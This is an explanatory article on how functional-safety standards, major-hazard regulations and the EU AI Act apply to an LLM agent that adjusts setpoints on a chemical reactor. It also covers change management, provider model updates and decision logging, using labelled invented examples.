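Two international standards set out how engineers should design and maintain safety instrumented systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard and mainly concerns suppliers of safety equipment, while IEC 61511 covers the process industries. Both deal with safety functions, which bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. On the stirred-tank reactor, closing a separate feed valve when the temperature passes the trip limit is a safety function. Lowering the inlet-flow setpoint after the jacket has fouled is ordinary control, although both actions reduce the feed. The legal and technical requirements for an agent depend largely on whether it performs a safety function or ordinary control.

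### Safety integrity levels

As slides by NTNU (2024), the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explain, engineers use a hazard and risk analysis to assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 defines the levels by how often the function may fail:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent or continuous demand |
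|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on how many demands the function faces. Suppose a plant tolerates one hazardous event in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year. In the earlier invented example, operators left the safety system with 0.2 demands a year, so it may fail in at most

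0.0005 / 0.2 = 0.25%

of them, which calls for SIL 2. The poor agent with false alarms raised the number to one demand a year. The limit then falls to 0.05%, which calls for SIL 3. An agent outside the safety system can therefore force the plant to install a better one.

These probabilities describe random hardware failures, such as a valve wearing out. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, such as a software bug or a wrong procedure, and only changing the design or the procedure removes it. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures by rating a component's systematic capability from 1 to 4. The rating expresses confidence that the component is free enough of these failures for use at the SIL with the same number. Suppliers earn it through development methods such as written specifications, reviews and tests, which become stricter at each level.

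IEC 61511 also requires engineers to verify the results of each project phase against that phase's requirements. Before the hazard is present, an assessment team that includes a senior person from outside the project must judge whether the safety system is ready. Everyone involved must be competent, and the plant needs a procedure for managing and reassessing their competence. For an LLM-based function, some of these people would have to understand language models as well as the process.

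An LLM fits this scheme badly. Engineers can trace an ordinary program's wrong output to a line of code or a missing requirement, but no written specification determines an LLM's parameters. Passing many tests doesn't provide the development evidence that systematic capability requires.

### AI in the functional-safety standards

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. The entry in the 2010 edition is narrower than that, covering only AI for fault correction. The next entry, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same ratings, and the two together nearly describe a recovery agent. A developer can still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

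ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, gives more detailed guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. As a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements that they could certify against. It classifies an AI component by how the system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
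|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Works inside a safety-related system, with automated decisions (A1) or without them (A2) |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop such a system, with the same distinction |
| C | Performs no safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

A recovery agent that changes setpoints seems to belong at level C. The report's example of this level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Level D would be hard to justify because a bad setpoint could still overheat the reactor, even if separate hardware stopped the agent from altering the trip logic.

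The second part of the classification divides the technology itself into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. If an LLM is in Class III, the report offers no adequate method for using it at any level from A1 to C, including as an agent with no safety function. A validator made of fixed code could be in Class I, which is a good reason to base the safety argument on the validator, the fallback and the trips rather than on the LLM.

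At levels A to C, the classification also allows learning only during development. An agent that kept training on its own recoveries would not qualify for these levels, because its behaviour would gradually move away from what engineers had tested.

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical specification that can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage can still change considerably. The scope in *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. A recovery agent needs this arrangement, so the specification could become more useful to plants than the 2010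 entry on fault correction.

### How the duties differ

Suppose one agent lowers the reactor's inlet-flow setpoint, and another decides when to close the trip valve.

| | Agent in the ordinary control system | Agent that performs a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Its errors are possible causes of an accident | Its correct response is one of the protections |
| IEC 61511 | The agent needs no SIL, but the trips that protect against it do | The whole function has to meet its SIL |
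| IEC 61508 on AI | The recommendation applies to safety software, so not directly | Not recommended above SIL 1 |
| TR 5469 | Probably level C | Level A1 |

Even if the agent has no SIL, engineers can't assume its errors are rare. Under IEC 61511, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, for an ordinary control system. The poorly performing agent in the earlier example caused 0.4 unnecessary demands a year, more than four times that rate, so its analysis would have to use 0.4 a year.

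The column that applies depends on the agent's function, not the software's name. A company might install an agent to avoid lost production and later remove a trip because the agent "always cuts the feed in time". The agent would then be performing a safety function without the required evidence.

Ordinary process control deserves attention in any case. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* attributes losses of hazardous substances to inadequate control of process conditions, especially during normal operation. It also lists poor process control and electrical risks as main or underlying causes of many major accidents, including Buncefield and BP Texas City.

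### Laws for major-hazard plants

The main US rule is the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992. It applies to processes with more than set quantities of listed chemicals, and generally to those with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The employer must analyse the hazards, update the analysis at least every five years, and document that equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, which safety standards such as IEC 61511 help to show. The rule doesn't mention AI, but an agent that changes how operators run a covered process also changes the process's technology and procedures, and the employer must assess those changes before making them.

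The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Both tiers need a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites also need a safety report, a safety management system and an internal emergency plan. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must review these documents and inform the authority before making it. Letting an LLM agent control an exothermic reactor in closed loop could well meet that test, though using it only to give advice that operators are free to ignore is less likely to.

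In Britain, the equivalent rules are the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. In England, the Environment Agency enforces them jointly with HSE or the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), according to the government's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*.

HSE says that general health and safety law sets goals, so it applies whatever technology a company uses. A company must assess the risks of any AI that affects workplace safety, including cyber security risks, and reduce those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also says that those who create a risk are best placed to control it, which suggests that a plant can't hand its responsibility to the LLM's provider. HSE has examined AI in process safety at major-hazard sites and plans new guidance in 2026/27. It will also study how relying on AI affects the thinking of people in these industries.

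Other regulators are studying the subject. ONR's *Characterisation of AI*, a report on the British nuclear regulator's website, proposes monitors that limit AI systems so that they are effective and safe. Norway's offshore regulator commissioned DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers AI in activities where a major accident is possible. These reports are less specific than a standard, and neither authorises a plant to install an agent.

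### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI. One of the two ways a system can qualify is as a safety component of critical infrastructure, which the European Commission lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production isn't on the list, so an ordinary chemical plant falls outside this category, however hazardous it is. Part of a chemical site might still qualify, such as a boiler house that supplies a town's heating network.

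The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is through product law. *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that an AI safety component is high-risk if its product falls under one of the listed EU laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. These include the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

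A recovery agent is harder to classify. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only performance optimisation or convenience no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, whatever its stated purpose. An agent sold as a way of avoiding lost production could therefore still qualify. A bad setpoint could overheat a reactor, although an independent trip should then stop the reactor. The definition doesn't settle whether to judge the agent with or without that trip.

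An agent that is a safety component must also be part of a product covered by one of those laws. EU pressure-equipment law doesn't cover the assembly of pressure equipment on site under the user's responsibility, which is how companies build many large plants. An agent for a whole plant built this way may therefore fall outside the high-risk category, while one sold as part of a packaged reactor could fall within it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) may help with such cases, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

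The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the critical-infrastructure category and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission will instead write the requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

A system already in service on the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A plant could therefore install an agent in 2027 and bring it under the Act by replacing the LLM in 2029. If the plant builds the agent for its own use and puts it into service under its own name, the plant is also legally the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act's exemption for testing before release excludes tests in real-world conditions, so a closed-loop trial on a working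 reactor would not qualify.

### What counts as a change

Process plants already manage change formally, because a change that looks harmless can invalidate an earlier hazard analysis. Under the US rule, the employer must consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety, the procedures it affects, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Staff must learn about the change before the altered process starts up.

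The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification, such as a new pump with the same rating and materials. A new LLM version should not qualify, even if the provider describes it as an improvement and its interface is unchanged, because no specification fixes which setpoints it will propose.

| What changes | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
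| Language model | It proposes smaller feed cuts or a different operating mode | All recorded and simulated faults |
| Prompt or retrieval query | The model no longer receives an interlock or limit | All faults, since one sentence can affect many decisions |
| Knowledge graph | A wrong tag or limit misleads the agent and perhaps the validator | Comparison with the plant, then faults involving the changed equipment |
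| Validator or digital twin | It accepts unsafe actions that it used to reject | Deliberately unsafe proposals, then all faults |
| Plant | The graph and the twin describe equipment that no longer exists | Updates to both, then the affected faults |

Physical changes to the plant can make the agent's graph out of date even if nobody changes the software. If maintenance staff remove the bypass from tank B201 on Monday and an engineer doesn't update the graph until Friday, the agent could propose a route through the missing pipe in the meantime. The work permit for removing the pipe could include withdrawing the agent's authority over that part of the plant until the graph is updated. Temporary changes need an end date in the graph, so that a hose fitted for a week doesn't remain available to the agent after that week.

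Changes made together can also hide each other's effects. If a new LLM proposes riskier actions and a new validator rejects more of them, the overall success rate may stay the same. Engineers should test the new LLM with the old validator first, then test the new validator with both the old and new LLMs.

### A provider updates the model

Vyas and colleagues warn that a provider may change a cloud model without notice, even though its versions are numbered. They recommend pinning the model, which means requesting a specific version instead of the latest, and recording its identifier with every decision. A plant could also run a few fixed test prompts every day. A sudden change in the model's proposals would suggest that the provider has changed the model without renaming it, although small differences may be random variation.

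Suppose the LLM's provider announces that it will withdraw the plant's pinned version in three months. The engineers replay 200 recorded and simulated faults with the old and new versions, keeping everything else the same. In these invented results, a case passes if the validator accepts a proposal in time.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 176 | 8 |
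| Old version fails | 12 | 4 |

The new version passes 188 cases and the old one 184. They disagree on 20 cases, of which the new version passes 12 and the old one 8. Two equally capable versions would split these cases at least this unevenly about half the time, so the higher total is weak evidence of an improvement. The eight cases that only the old version passes deserve more attention than the total. If six of them involve a stuck cooling valve, the new version is worse at handling one of the reactor's most dangerous faults.

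Vyas and colleagues also want the output format to stay fixed, because they expect format errors to be more common than worse reasoning and because software can detect format errors. If a field name changed, the validator could not use a proposed feed cut, even a correct one.

An action must pass the validator, but passing doesn't prove that it is safe. Suppose a separate, more detailed simulator tests the 188 accepted actions and shows that two would overheat the reactor. The old version usually cut the feed to 80%, well inside the digital twin's limit, while the new one often chooses 87%, just inside it. The validator hasn't changed, but the new version's proposals are close enough to the limit for an error in the twin to matter, which the old version's were not.

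The engineers respond by requiring spare cooling capacity in the simulation. This changes the validator, so they replay all 200 faults with both versions. If the new version meets the agreed criteria, people responsible for operations, process control and safety review the results, including any faults it handles worse. At least one reviewer should not have worked on the update. The approval should state which model, prompt, graph, validator and twin the engineers tested together.

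The new version can then run alongside the old one, without controlling the plant, before it takes over. The switch should happen when no recovery is in progress, because a different model might misinterpret a half-finished plan. Plant staff also decide in advance what would make them switch back, such as an unexpected trip or a sharp rise in rejected proposals.

The plant can roll back only while the old version is available. Once the provider withdraws it, the plant has to return the decisions to its operators or keep the agent in an advisory role. Running the model on the plant's own computers avoids this problem because staff can keep a copy. Restoring every old file can also be dangerous. If the plant removed the bypass during the same month, the old knowledge graph would still show it. The engineers should restore the old model but keep the graph that matches the plant.

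### The decision log

Vyas and colleagues consider a decision log non-negotiable for industrial use. It should contain each proposed action, the plant knowledge that the software retrieved, the validator's verdict and the outcome. The reactor's log might contain an entry like this, with invented values:

```
state read      14:03:12   temperature 5 K below limit, cooling valve 100% open
fault report    fouled jacket, 71%; temperature sensor error, 22%
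versions        model M7, prompt P12, graph G31, validator V9, twin D14
context         limits and interlocks for the reactor feed
proposal 1      feed 95%   rejected: temperature still rising
proposal 2      feed 80%   accepted
command sent    14:03:58   inlet-flow setpoint 80%
outcome         14:04:20   measured flow 80%; temperature falling by 14:15
```

A full entry would also store the complete prompt and the model's exact output, because investigators can't rely on running the model again. The same prompt may produce a different output, and the provider may have withdrawn that version. Investigators can still run the stored proposal through the saved validator and check whether it gives the same result.

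The measurements are as important as the text. Taukoor and colleagues showed that the same command can be safe in one machine state and unsafe in another, so nobody can tell from a log of commands alone whether an approval was correct. The two times in the example also show that the state was 46 seconds old when the command was sent.

Suppose the reactor overheats after the feed cut. If the sensor was faulty, investigators can see that the diagnosis listed a sensor fault as the second possibility and that the twin simulated only fouling. If a limit was missing from the retrieved context, they can look for the mistake in the graph or the query. If the setpoint changed but the measured flow didn't, the valve may have stuck.

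The log should also include rejected proposals, timeouts, uses of the fallback and decisions to do nothing. Otherwise, investigators would see only the commands that reached the plant and might miss weeks of increasingly poor proposals.

The US rule requires employers to start investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, and to keep the report for five years. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. Six months could be too short for a recovery agent, because an error in the graph may stay hidden until the next time a particular pump fails. Keeping the log for at least five years would match the retention period for US incident reports and cover the usual interval between hazard analyses. The agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete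 them, and the log should be on a separate system so that a crash or an attack on the agent doesn't destroy the evidence.
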